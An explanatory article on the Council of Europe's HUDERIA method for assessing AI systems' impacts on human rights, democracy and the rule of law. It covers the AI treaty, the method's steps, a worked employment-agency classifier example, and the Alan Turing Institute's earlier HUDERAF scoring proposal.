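# HUDERIA: the Council of Europe's method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems

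## What is HUDERIA, and does anyone have to use it?

HUDERIA is a method for judging how an artificial intelligence (AI) system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The name is short for "Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law Impact Assessment". The Council of Europe publishes it as voluntary guidance for public bodies and private companies. A team using the method studies the system and its setting, consults the people the system may affect, assesses the possible harms, and plans how to prevent or repair them.

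The guidance consists of the HUDERIA Methodology, which sets out the general approach, and the HUDERIA Model, which supplies working materials such as questions to ask about a system and examples of harm. The Council finished the Methodology in 2024 but has so far adopted only the first part of the Model, which covers context-based risk analysis (COBRA).

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states based in Strasbourg. People often confuse it with the European Union (EU), a separate body whose 27 members all also belong to the Council. The Council is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and the court that enforces it. It drafts treaties, which each state can choose whether to join, and issues recommendations and guidance, but unlike the EU, it cannot pass laws for its members. Its decision-making body is the Committee of Ministers, made up of the members' foreign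 ministers, whose deputies handle most of the business.

The two organisations also approach AI differently. Eray (2024), in *Digitalization and AI in Local Government*, describes the EU's AI Act as market regulation of AI products. The Council's AI treaty covers the whole life cycle of AI systems where it affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council developed HUDERIA alongside that treaty.

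### Human rights due diligence

The basic concepts in HUDERIA are older than the current concern with AI. In 2011 the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which ask companies to carry out "human rights due diligence". This means finding out how their activities harm or might harm people, acting on the findings, checking whether the action worked, and reporting on it publicly. Ordinary corporate risk management looks instead at risks to the company. If a faulty system wrongly cuts off someone's benefits, for example, due diligence starts with the harm to that person, who may be unable to pay the rent, rather than with the company's risk of a lawsuit.

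No organisation can deal with every possible harm at once, so the Guiding Principles tell companies to begin with the most severe. HUDERIA adopts the same notion of severity and adds probability. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), the consolidated edition of the guidance, defines the variables as follows:

- **Scale** is the seriousness of the harm.
- **Scope** is the number of people affected and the time over which the impact lasts. It also takes in whether those people are especially vulnerable.
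- **Reversibility** is the degree to which someone can restore the affected people to their earlier situation, or to an equivalent one.
- **Probability** is the likelihood that the harm will occur.

Severity combines scale, scope and reversibility. Probability stays separate, so a harm can be severe and unlikely at the same time.

Examples in the COBRA resources include a chatbot that a small local charity uses to tell survivors of domestic violence about shelters, and a government identity platform that controls access to social benefits for more than 50 million people. A wrong answer from the chatbot might harm only one person, but that person could end up back in a violent home, so the harm is small in scope but large in scale, and it may be irreversible. A brief fault in the identity platform could have an enormous scope, locking out millions, but the government could probably repair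 most of the damage by paying the benefits late. HUDERIA has no fixed formula for ranking the two harms, and the Council advises users to look out for both patterns.

These variables are harder to apply to democracy and the rule of law. The Guiding Principles concern harm to people's human rights, whereas damage to an election or a court system may have no single identifiable victim. For such cases, the Council suggests giving weight to widespread and long-lasting effects on institutions and society as well as on individuals.

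### From a feasibility study to adopted guidance

Three successive committees have worked on HUDERIA. In 2019 the Council asked its Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a treaty on AI was feasible. CAHAI completed its feasibility study in December 2020 and recommended a mix of binding and non-binding instruments. Its Policy Development Group also outlined an impact assessment and asked the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to turn the outline into something usable. David Leslie and colleagues at the institute submitted a proposal in September 2021 that was considerably more prescriptive than the text the Council eventually adopted.

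CAHAI's mandate ended that year, and the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in 2022. Its main job was to negotiate the treaty. All 46 member states took part, along with the EU and non-members including the United States, Canada and Japan. The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024.

The CAI adopted the HUDERIA Methodology on 28 November 2024. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024), Leslie and two colleagues from the Turing Institute presented the planned contents of the Model at the same meeting, along with a possible website to guide users through the process. The CAI intended to adopt the Model's resources during 2025, but it adopted only the COBRA part, on 5 November 2025, at a plenary that the Council of Europe's *CAI Concludes with Final Plenary Meeting* (2025) describes as the committee's last.

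The unfinished parts passed to the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), which began work on 1 January 2026 and has a mandate until the end of 2027. Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain, who chaired the CAI when it adopted the Methodology, now chairs the CDNET. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) records that Leslie advised the new committee as an invited expert at its first meeting, in April 2026. The Council published the Methodology and the COBRA resources together that month.

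### What the treaty requires

The Council's Framework Convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It overlaps with HUDERIA in Chapter V, which has one provision, Article 16, on managing risks and impacts.

Article 16 requires each state that joins the treaty to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of a system's context and intended use, and of how severe and likely its impacts are. They must apply repeatedly over the system's life and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also provide for testing before first use and for considering the views of the people whose rights are at stake. Each state must also assess whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium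 or a ban (the Council of Europe calls such prohibitions "red lines").

Article 16 and HUDERIA share much of their vocabulary, and both call for assessment to continue after a system goes into use. But the article leaves the choice of method to each state.

The treaty binds states, and it affects companies only through what states do. It covers public authorities and any private firms acting on their behalf. For the rest of the private sector, a state can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures" that serve the treaty's purpose. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty register, includes declarations on this choice. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine has chosen other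 measures. The EU has declared that it will apply the principles and obligations by implementing its AI Act, so a company selling an AI system in the EU can find its duties in that law.

The treaty also has gaps in coverage. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. National defence falls outside the treaty altogether. Research and development is also excluded, except where testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

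As of December 2026, the treaty is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, followed by a waiting period of at least three months. Signing the treaty signals support, but a state is bound only once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty is in force. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch register listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more ratifications had arrived the next day, the treaty could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

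Fifteen of the Council's 46 member states have signed the treaty, among them the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other signatories are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. None of the EU's 27 members has signed separately. Once the treaty is in force, the Council can invite non-member countries that did not help draft it to join, but only if every existing party consents (Council of Europe, 2025).

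Once the treaty is in force, a Conference of the Parties will follow how states implement it. Until then, the CDNET acts as the treaty's custodian, according to the Council of Europe's *New Committee Established*. The committee is therefore promoting a binding treaty that is not yet in force while writing non-binding guidance on the same subject, which may help explain why people confuse the two.

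### HUDERIA's legal standing

The CAI states in the introduction to the Methodology that HUDERIA is stand-alone guidance, is not mandatory, and is not an aid to interpreting the Framework Convention.

That last exclusion matters because of how treaties are interpreted. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a scholarly article on the treaty's obligations, points out that the rules for interpretation come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Those rules start from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context, but they also give weight to later agreements between the parties about what the words mean. The disclaimer makes it very hard for a lawyer to argue that HUDERIA's detailed account of stakeholder consultation shows what states meant by the much vaguer language in Article 16.

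States that join the treaty may use all of HUDERIA, part of it or none of it. They may also rewrite it or keep their existing risk assessment rules. They must still meet the baseline in Chapter V, and using HUDERIA does not guarantee that they will. For example, the Methodology allows a ministry to carry out only a COBRA analysis, but if nobody then monitored the system, the government could be in breach of Article 16 once the treaty bound it. A state with good rules of its own could comply fully without using HUDERIA.

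A government could make HUDERIA compulsory in its own country, and a public buyer could require it in a contract. The duty to use it would then come from the national law or the contract. It would be odd to impose the COBRA resources word for word, though, because the Council describes them as neither examples of best practice nor minimum standards.

### Conflicting official descriptions

People working for the Council have not always described HUDERIA this way. In slides from December 2024 for the Council's Congress of Local and Regional Authorities, Eray wrongly listed HUDERIA among the treaty's risk and impact management requirements.

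The Council of Europe's statements on whether HUDERIA implements the Framework Convention came into conflict in 2026. In its preface to the COBRA resources, the Council of Europe says that HUDERIA has a "facilitative role" but is "not a means for implementing the Framework Convention". This goes further than the earlier disclaimers, and the sentence does not appear in the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), the version that the CAI originally adopted. Yet on 23 June 2026, about two months after the consolidated edition came out, the CDNET called the HUDERIA Model its "principal operational instrument for giving effect to the Framework Convention's provisions in practice". It did so in the Council of Europe's *Comments on Congress of Local and Regional Authorities Recommendation 546 (2026)* (2026), a response to proposals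 on local governments' use of AI.

Giving effect to a treaty's provisions seems to mean implementing them, so the two statements, read literally, contradict each other. A charitable reading is that the preface concerns legal status and means that using HUDERIA does not discharge a state's obligations, while the CDNET was writing about practical help and its own toolbox. The CDNET cannot compel states to act, and HUDERIA is probably the most concrete thing it can offer a town council that wants to assess an AI system. On the legal question, the preface should prevail because it is part of the guidance, and a committee's comments on another body's recommendation cannot change what the guidance is. But a local official who read only the comments could easily conclude that using the Model is how to comply with the treaty.

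A smaller discrepancy concerns how far governments have endorsed the text. In a news item of 25 February 2026, the Council of Europe announced that the Committee of Ministers had "approved" the COBRA resources (*HUDERIA Model*, 2026), and the consolidated edition uses the same verb for both the resources and the Methodology. But the formal decision of that day (Council of Europe, *HUDERIA Model*, 2026) records only that the ministers' deputies "took note of" the resources, which means acknowledging them without necessarily agreeing with them. The formal decision is better evidence of what the deputies did, and it matches the procedure for the Methodology, which the CAI had sent to the ministers in 2024 "to be taken note of".

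HUDERIA is not binding, and it carries less political weight than a recommendation from the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers. Under the Council's founding statute, the Committee of Ministers can ask member governments to report what they have done about its recommendations. The Council's Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) adopted the HUDERIA Methodology as a "sui generis" tool, meaning one in a category of its own, so governments do not have to tell the Council whether they use it.

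## How does a HUDERIA assessment work, step by step?

A HUDERIA assessment has four elements: context-based risk analysis (COBRA), a stakeholder engagement process (SEP), a risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan. The team then reviews its work repeatedly until it retires the system. The Council of Europe considers it logical to begin with COBRA, but users may change the order or use only some of the elements. Pak, a legal adviser to the CAI, explains in *Introducing the HUDERIA*, a set of slides on the draft method, that the method allows this discretion because national authorities know their own country's circumstances and are better placed to make the policy choices.

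One example in the COBRA resources is a regional employment agency that uses a machine learning classifier, a program that sorts cases using patterns in past data. The classifier filters and ranks about 10,000 applicants a year for short-term public-sector contracts. The Council gives no further details. Suppose the agency trained the classifier on its own hiring records, and its caseworkers read only the applications near the top of the ranking. These two details, and all the agency's answers and figures below, are illustrative and do not come from the Council.

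### Context-based risk analysis (COBRA)

COBRA has four steps: preliminary scoping, analysis of risk factors, mapping of potential impacts, and triage.

In preliminary scoping, the team describes the system, the people who use it and the people it may affect. The agency would write down what the classifier is for, what data it was trained on, whether anyone has checked those data for bias, and how much control the caseworkers have over the ranking. It would also list the groups that the ranking may affect, noting characteristics such as age and disability, and outline who is responsible for what. Much of this information may already be in the project's business case. The Council suggests a team with both technical and non-technical members.

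Next, the team looks for risk factors, which are features of the system or its setting that are associated with a higher chance of harm without necessarily causing it. Resources A, B and C contain 34 numbered entries for this step. Most consist of one or more questions and an explanation, and some have an example.

Resource A covers the application context: the sector, the applicable law, the system's reach and any history of discrimination. For one entry, the team considers whether the sector or its data contains patterns of unfair treatment, and how likely the system is to repeat them. If the agency's staff rarely hired people over 55 in the past, the classifier may have learned to rank older applicants low.

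Resource A also has an entry for the number of people affected. The Council labels the agency's 10,000 applicants "moderate" and a health insurer's system covering 1.2 million people "large". It sets no boundary between the two, so an agency with 200,000 applicants would have to pick its own label.

Resource B covers design and development, including data quality, cybersecurity, testing and how well the system's outputs can be explained. Its first question is what other approaches "besides building the AI system could feasibly address" the need. The agency might find that published eligibility rules and a better application form would do most of the sorting. A later entry covers performance measures. The Council warns that accuracy alone can hide weaknesses. For example, a classifier that is right about 95% of all applicants could still be wrong about half of those with a disability, if that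 group is small enough.

Resource C covers deployment, including staff training, misuse and how close the system is to the decision. One of its questions is "Does the AI system have a high level of automation or operational 'autonomy'?" The Council cautions that people can rely on a system's output so heavily that their supervision becomes "illusory", so the agency may not be able to answer no just because a caseworker signs every shortlist. If no caseworker ever opens the bottom 7,000 applications, the classifier has in effect rejected those applicants by itself.

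### Mapping the possible impacts

The team then works out how these risk factors could affect people and institutions. It checks whether the system operates close to decisions or actions that affect people, identifies the relevant areas of concern, and describes each possible impact, including whether it would differ between groups. The Council wants the team to record beneficial impacts too, partly because a system can distribute its benefits unfairly.

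Two of the resources help here. Resource E describes 17 areas of concern, from physical and mental integrity to the rule of law, and gives examples of AI-related risks and potentially relevant legal provisions for each. Resource F lists 35 domains in six sectors and matches each domain with areas from Resource E, so a team can look up its own domain and get a first list of areas to check.

Resource F covers employment under both public administration and essential private services. It describes the domain almost identically in both places but lists different rights. Both lists include privacy, equality and labour rights. The public list adds physical and mental integrity, peaceful assembly and association, and health and social protection, while the private list adds physical liberty and movement, and education. The Council does not explain the difference, and some of it is hard to justify.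 For example, freedom of association covers trade unions, and a private recruiter's classifier could also learn to reject union members. The lists are only illustrative, so the agency would do well to check both.

For each impact, the team makes a first estimate of scale, scope, reversibility and probability. It may then combine the estimates into a level of risk, using a calculation, a matrix or a set of written rules. The choice of method can change the result. The guidance would allow one agency to require a full assessment whenever discrimination against a protected group is likely, and another to give most weight to the number of people affected and conclude that a few hundred missed short-term contracts a year is a moderate problem.

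The European Commission's method for EU-funded AI researchers is more specific than HUDERIA. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that researchers apply a four-level scale for likelihood and severity to each right separately. They do not use numeric scores or average the results across rights, so a good result for privacy cannot offset a bad one for equality. HUDERIA users could also avoid averaging across rights, but the Council does not tell them to.

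### Triage and the zero questions

Triage is the point at which the team decides how much more work the system needs. The Council describes several possible results:

- The system is unlikely to affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so the team can stop.
- The team has found possible impacts, but they are insignificant or unlikely, and it can again stop.
- The system is incompatible with respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The organisation decides not to build or use it, and no further assessment is necessary.
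- The possible impacts are serious, which may justify consulting stakeholders and taking other measures to manage the risks.

Read literally, the "or" in the second result would let a team stop when a harm is unlikely but catastrophic. This reading fits poorly with the Council's advice elsewhere to take account of grave harms that affect few people, and a careful team would not rely on it. The Council leaves the thresholds for "insignificant", "unlikely" and "serious" to national authorities or, where applicable, the project team.

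The agency's classifier would probably need further assessment. It affects people's access to work, it was trained on past hiring decisions, and a person will read few of the applications it ranks low.

Triage also includes an initial decision on whether the system should exist at all. The Council supplies six "zero questions" to help the team judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks. For the agency, they would come to something like this:

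1. Is AI appropriate for this problem, or would existing methods do the job better? Caseworkers may be slow, but the agency should ask what extra risk the classifier brings.
2. How far will the system meet the agency's needs? Faster shortlisting is of little use if the people on the shortlist turn out to be unsuitable.
3. Will its impacts be equitable across the groups it affects?
4. Are the data good and representative enough for the system to work safely and avoid harmful bias? Past hiring records say little about people whom the agency never hired.
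5. Does the agency have the staff and money to run the system properly and reduce its risks?
6. How might someone misuse the system or extend it beyond its purpose? A ministry could later want to use the rankings to decide whose unemployment benefits to cut.

A bad answer to one of these questions does not automatically stop the project. The questions are only for weighing benefits against risks. Whether a system is incompatible with human rights is a separate question, and the Council offers no comparable list for answering it. If the classifier unlawfully discriminated against disabled applicants, the agency could not justify the discrimination by showing that the classifier saved a lot of time.

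### Stakeholder engagement process (SEP)

The SEP brings in the views of people the system may affect. Pak described a diligent SEP as "essential" for taking those views into account, but in the adopted Methodology, the Council says only that users can consider whether to run it and that COBRA's results should inform how much people take part.

A weakness of this sequence is that a team may carry out COBRA without talking to any applicants, then use its findings to decide whether to consult them. If the agency's staff have not noticed that the online form times out for people using screen readers, they may underestimate the risk and skip the consultation that would have revealed it. HUDERIA lets its users change the order of the elements, so the agency could avoid this by talking to a few applicants and disability organisations during scoping.

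The SEP has five steps. The first is a stakeholder analysis, in which the team identifies the people who may affect the system or be affected by it, and compares their interests, rights and vulnerabilities. The Council suggests including people who face a disproportionate risk, are especially vulnerable to the harm, or have little influence over how the system works. Long-term unemployed applicants might fit all three descriptions.

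The second step is "positionality reflection", in which the assessors consider how their education, social and economic position, work history and institution affect their ability to recognise who might suffer harm. If everyone on the agency's team has a degree and a permanent job, they may think of a rejected application as an inconvenience, when for some applicants it means another month without rent money. The team can then look for the missing viewpoints, and should consider bringing in outside experts, for example in human rights law.

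In the third step, the team sets objectives for the engagement. The agency might want applicants to check its list of harms, for instance, or to help redesign the ranking. In the fourth step, the team chooses a method that suits both the objectives and the people. An online survey is cheap, but it will miss applicants without reliable internet access, so the agency might also hold meetings at job centres. The Council's criteria for this step include accessibility, non-discrimination, clear responsibility for following up on mitigation measures and, where appropriate, publishing the findings and action plans. In the fifth step, the team carries out the engagement and documents it.

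According to the Council of Europe, the CDNET adopted two Model components with more detailed guidance on these steps at its meeting of 21 to 23 October 2026, one on stakeholder engagement and one on roles and responsibilities. The consolidated edition of April 2026 predates both and lists them as future work. When the committee discussed a draft of the engagement component that April, the Council of Europe recorded calls for more attention to people a system affects indirectly. In the agency's case, these could include children who depend on an applicant's wages.

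### Risk and impact assessment

The third element examines more closely the harms found during COBRA and any engagement. The Council intends it mainly for systems identified in triage as posing significant risks.

It has two steps. First, the team works out how each impact could come about and looks for impacts it has missed. This step is deliberately open-ended. The agency may know from COBRA that the classifier could disadvantage disabled people, and now needs to find out how. Perhaps the classifier treats a gap in employment caused by a hospital stay as a sign of unreliability.

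In the second step, the team reassesses the four variables in more depth. For scale, it asks who could suffer a harm most acutely and whether any of their characteristics make them more vulnerable to it. Missing out on a three-month contract may be a minor setback for an applicant with savings but a serious one for an applicant about to lose their home.

For scope, the team considers both the total number of people affected and each group's "level of exposure", which the Council of Europe defines as the proportion of the group that the system adversely affects. The two can differ greatly, since a small number of people can be a large share of a small group.

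Suppose the agency tests the classifier on last year's 10,000 applications and finds that it wrongly ranked 900 suitable people so low that no caseworker would have read their applications. Of the 10,000 applicants, 400 had career gaps caused by illness or disability, and 240 of them were among the 900. The other 660 people harmed, a majority, had no such gap. But the level of exposure was 60% among applicants with these gaps and only about 7% among the other 9,600. A team that looked only at the number of people harmed might try to improve the classifier's general accuracy and fail to notice that it was shutting out most of a vulnerable group.

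Scope also includes cumulative effects. The Council suggests asking whether the system could do wider damage alongside other systems with a similar function, or reinforce long-standing disadvantages. If neighbouring agencies bought the same classifier, it could rank someone too low in every region because of a career gap, and each rejection would lengthen that gap. An agency that studied only its own applicants would miss this.

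To judge reversibility, the team considers how much effort it would take to repair the harm, taking into account that some groups need more help than others. The agency could offer a wrongly rejected applicant the next suitable contract, but that would not restore a home the applicant had lost in the meantime. The team can estimate probability from expert judgement, numerical analysis or knowledge of the context. The test on last year's applications would be good evidence that the ranking problem will recur, but the agency might have much less evidence for estimating the chance of a data breach.

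### Mitigation plan

In the fourth element, the team decides what to do about the harms. It considers how the harms relate to one another and, if it cannot address them all at once, prioritizes them by severity and probability. Delay can make a harm harder to reverse, which is a reason to address it sooner. The team must also take account of its legal obligations.

The Council offers a "mitigation hierarchy" with four options, from most to least preferred:

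1. **Avoid** the harm by changing the system, or the way the organisation develops or uses it, at the outset. The agency could remove career gaps from the classifier's inputs.
2. **Mitigate** the harm by making changes that reduce it. Caseworkers could read a sample of low-ranked applications every week.
3. **Restore** people to their earlier situation or an equivalent one, for instance by offering a wrongly rejected applicant the next suitable contract.
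4. **Compensate** people, in money or otherwise, when the other options are neither possible nor effective. The agency could pay for lost wages.

Before launch, only the first two options are likely to matter, because no one has been harmed yet. Once the system is in use, the agency may need several at once. For example, it might offer someone a new contract and also correct the classifier so that others are not harmed in the same way.

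Removing career gaps from the classifier's inputs might not avoid the harm, because the classifier could pick up the same information from a proxy, such as an applicant's total years of experience relative to their age. The agency would need to test it again after the change. If the problem persisted, the agency could return to the zero questions, which the Council says users can revisit at this stage, and decide to abandon the classifier.

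The plan should also cover access to remedies where appropriate. The Council advises users to consider which complaint and accountability procedures already exist and apply them to the AI system. People can hardly use these procedures if they do not know that a classifier ranked them or cannot understand the result. The agency could tell every rejected applicant about the classifier's role, give the main reasons for the ranking in plain language, and explain how to ask for a human review. Whether an applicant has a right to compensation depends on national and international law, not on HUDERIA.

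At the end of this element, the team should have a written description of the measures it will take, who is responsible for each, and how it will monitor them. Where appropriate, it should also have an accessible outline of the remedies. The Methodology includes a simple four-column layout for recording the results, which the agency might fill in like this:

| Area of concern | Possible impact | Result of assessment | Mitigation approach |
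|---|---|---|---|
| Equality and non-discrimination | Classifier ranks applicants with health-related career gaps too low | Serious; 240 people a year, 60% of the group; partly reversible; likely | Avoid: remove career gaps from the inputs and retest before launch |
| Privacy and data protection | Data breach exposes health details in applications | Serious; up to 10,000 people a year; hard to reverse; unlikely | Mitigate: collect fewer health details and restrict access |
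| Labour and employment | Applicants cannot find out why they missed a contract | Moderate; most rejected applicants; reversible; very likely | Mitigate: give reasons and offer human review |

For now, the agency would have to design any fuller record itself. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) sets a deadline of 31 December 2027 for templates and a workflow for HUDERIA documentation. In April 2026, the CDNET postponed discussing them until other parts of the Model were further along.

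### When to review the assessment

The Council expects the team to plan for monitoring and reassessment in every phase of the system's life, up to its retirement. It leaves the timing and triggers to HUDERIA's users, but notes that fast-changing settings may need more frequent reviews.

Some events that call for a review come from the system itself or the way an organisation uses it, such as new data, a redesign, integration with other software, a security vulnerability or an incident that harms someone. For example, the agency should review its assessment if its supplier updates the classifier or if a rejected applicant wins a discrimination case.

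Other events happen in the outside world, and they could make the classifier's rankings less reliable even if the software stays the same. A new law might change what the agency may ask applicants, or a recession might bring in thousands of people with work histories unlike those in the training data.

The assessment also needs review when a system's purpose changes. The Council gives the example of a face recognition system for confirming people's identity that is later used to pick out petty criminals at a concert. If the employment agency began using its classifier to fill permanent posts, it would need to update or repeat the assessment, because an applicant who was wrongly ranked could then lose a career rather than a few months' work.

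## What did the Alan Turing Institute propose, and what did the Council of Europe change?

The Alan Turing Institute's 2021 proposal was much stricter than the method the Council of Europe adopted. It included a numerical score for each possible harm, instructions for some teams to stop, and a final structured argument that the team had met its goals. The Council kept the general order of the work but left most of the conclusions to national authorities and project teams.

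In *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) called the whole method HUDERAF and used the name HUDERIA only for its third part, the impact assessment. The Council later used HUDERIA as the name for the entire method.

Some of the strictness came from CAHAI's Policy Development Group, which had asked for a way to grade the likelihood and extent of risks, and for pre-emptive measures where a high risk could not be mitigated. Leslie and colleagues also designed HUDERAF to help organisations comply with a binding legal framework on AI, which the Council was then preparing.

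### The four parts of HUDERAF

COBRA developed from the first part, the preliminary context-based risk analysis. The team first summarizes the project, its data, the people it may affect and the rights at stake. It then answers a questionnaire about risk factors and possible harms. The blank form is about 130 pages long, but Leslie and colleagues intended it to be interactive. Simple conditional rules would turn the answers into a report with a provisional risk level and a list of actions for the team to take in the later parts.

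HUDERAF sorts risk factors into three levels. A prohibitive factor indicates possible harm so serious that the team should take precautions before going further, which may mean giving up the project. A major factor indicates a significant risk that the team may be able to reduce to a tolerable level, and a moderate factor indicates a lesser risk that is easier to reduce. The form also displays a "STOP" message if a project has no legal basis. The employment agency from the previous section would see this message if it had no legal authority to rank applicants by algorithm, however good its data were.

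The second part of the proposal, the stakeholder engagement process, has almost the same five steps as the adopted version. The main difference is that in the proposal's last step, people whose rights are at stake review the earlier work with the team. They also have a larger role in the third part, the impact assessment, where they help the team judge how severe each harm would be and design the mitigation plan with it. In the adopted Methodology, the Council of Europe recommends their input on the plan only "if and as appropriate".

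The fourth part is the assurance case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the team has met its stated goals. The team chooses goals such as safety or fairness and works out what properties the system needs to meet them. The team then acts to give the system those properties and collects evidence of what it did.

For the employment agency, one goal might be fairness to disabled applicants. The agency could claim that its classifier no longer ranks people lower because of career gaps caused by illness. As evidence, it might compare how the classifier ranked last year's applications before and after career gaps were removed from the inputs. A disability organisation could then check whether the comparison supports the claim. A mitigation plan is less useful for this check because it mostly describes what the agency intends to do.

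### How the scoring works

HUDERAF gives each possible harm a risk index number (RIN), which is the sum of three scores:

**RIN = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood**

| Gravity | Number of people affected | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or minor: 1 | Up to 10,000: 0.5 | Unlikely: 1 |
| Serious: 2 | 10,001 to 100,000: 1 | Possible: 2 |
| Critical: 3 | 100,001 to 1 million: 1.5 | Likely: 3 |
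| Catastrophic: 4 | Over 1 million: 2 | Very likely: 4 |

The RIN ranges from 2.5 to 10. A RIN of up to 5 means low risk, 5.5 or 6 moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 high, and 8 or more very high. In the proposal's example of discrimination, the harm scores 3 for gravity, 1 for the number of people and 2 for likelihood, which gives a RIN of 6, or moderate risk.

The formula has some sensible properties. The number of people affected can add at most 2 points, half the maximum for gravity or likelihood, so a harm does not need thousands of victims to count as a high risk. A very likely catastrophic harm to one person scores 8.5, which is very high. No catastrophic harm can score below 5.5, however unlikely it is.

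But a minor harm can score higher than a catastrophic one if it is likely enough and affects enough people. A very likely minor harm to over a million people scores 7 (1 + 2 + 4), while a possible catastrophic harm to fewer than 10,000 people scores 6.5 (4 + 0.5 + 2). An app that annoys millions of users with bad recommendations could therefore score higher than a medical system that might kill several thousand patients. Both risks would be labelled "high", but a team that set its priorities by score would deal with the recommendations first.

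The formula also does badly on the employment agency's three harms, using the ratings from the table in the previous section:

- **Discrimination** against applicants with health-related career gaps is serious and likely, and affects fewer than 10,000 people. It scores 5.5 (2 + 0.5 + 3).
- **A data breach** that exposes health details is serious but unlikely, and affects up to 10,000 people. It scores 3.5 (2 + 0.5 + 1).
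- **Missing explanations** for rejected applicants are a moderate harm but very likely, and affect fewer than 10,000 people. They score 5.5 (1 + 0.5 + 4).

So unlawful discrimination and missing explanations get the same score, although the agency could fix the missing explanations with a better letter. The formula has no separate term for reversibility, and it ignores how large a share of a group the system harms. The RIN would be the same whether the classifier shut out 6% or 60% of applicants with health-related career gaps.

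The discrimination score also shows an inconsistency in the proposal. Leslie and colleagues describe a likely, serious harm to up to 10,000 people as a high risk, but under their tables it scores 5.5, which is moderate.

### Is adding the scores a mistake?

Multiplying severity by likelihood, as risk managers often do, instead of adding them would not have solved the problem. If HUDERAF added gravity to the number of people and multiplied the result by likelihood, the minor harm to over a million people would score 12 and the possible catastrophe 9, a wider gap than adding produces. Multiplication also lowers the ranking of rare disasters. An unlikely catastrophe and a very likely minor harm, each affecting fewer than 10,000 people, both have a RIN of 5.5, but multiplying would give them 4.5 and 6. This is a fair argument for adding, at least in a method meant to give grave harms serious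 weight.

A deeper problem is that the numbers are only labels for ordered categories. Adding them makes sense only if, for example, going from "serious" to "critical" matters exactly as much as going from "possible" to "likely". It is hard to see how anyone could show that.

Leslie and colleagues treat RIN scores as ordinal, meaning that a higher number indicates a higher risk but not how much higher. The scores are also provisional, and the team revisits them with stakeholders during the impact assessment.

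The first part of this reply does not help much, because the formula can get the order itself wrong. The second part is stronger, because a team that talked to patients would soon notice that it had ranked bad recommendations above possible deaths. However, in HUDERAF, as in COBRA, a first score that is too low could lead the team to consult fewer of the people who might have corrected it.

### Rating harms without numbers

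By contrast, the European Commission research ethics note that Rijo reported on, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), uses four levels instead of numerical scores and does not average across rights. Mantelero wrote it for applicants for EU research funding and the experts who review their projects, and included a questionnaire for each group and a worked case study. According to a legal notice at the front, the note is not official EU guidance.

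The ban on averaging would have changed little in HUDERAF, which already gave each harm its own RIN. The problem with the RIN is that, within a single harm, a high likelihood can make up for low gravity.

That trouble is easier to prevent without numbers. The designer of a table of ratings can rank a possible catastrophe above a very likely nuisance without looking for a formula that produces this result, and anyone who wants to dispute the decision can see it. But the designer still has to make that decision, and verbal ratings can hide disagreement, since two researchers may both rate a harm "high" and mean quite different things. HUDERAF, by contrast, used a clear threshold of 10,000 people, so two teams with the same estimate would give the same score for that part.

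### What the Council changed

The Council of Europe chose neither approach for HUDERIA. It leaves the choice of method to authorities and project teams, so an agency could still use the RIN.

| | HUDERAF (2021) | HUDERIA Methodology (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Level of risk | A RIN for each harm | No prescribed method |
| First estimate of risk | Gravity, number of people, likelihood | Scale, scope, reversibility, probability |
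| Deciding whether to stop | "STOP" message if there is no legal basis | Zero questions, and a judgement on whether the system is compatible with human rights |
| Deciding which harms to address first | Mainly severity | Severity and probability |
| Final element | Assurance case | Mitigation plan |

The RIN can mislead, but without it, assessments are harder for outsiders to check. Under HUDERAF, an outsider could take a team's three scores, redo the sum and challenge any score that looked wrong. An outsider checking a HUDERIA assessment first has to find out what method the team used, and may have no second assessment to compare with the team's.

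The change from an automatic stop to the zero questions involves a similar trade-off. A fixed rule works well for a clear defect that no benefit can outweigh, such as the lack of a legal basis, but less well for judging whether a system's impacts will be equitable, which depends on the setting and on evidence that someone has to weigh. The Council could have kept a few automatic stops and used the zero questions for everything else. Instead, a team under pressure to launch its system makes both kinds of decision itself, unless national law removes that choice.

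The new role of probability is easier to defend. In HUDERAF, probability was secondary when the team decided which harms to address first, whereas the adopted text refers to the "relative probability and severity" of the impacts. Suppose the employment agency can tackle only one problem this year. The data breach could affect up to 10,000 people and would be hard to reverse, so it might come first on severity alone. But the breach is unlikely, and the agency has already found in a test that the classifier ranks disabled applicants too low. Most people would want the agency to fix the classifier first. However, a team may use a low probability estimate, perhaps based on very little evidence, to put off dealing with a possible disaster.

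### When the changes happened, and why

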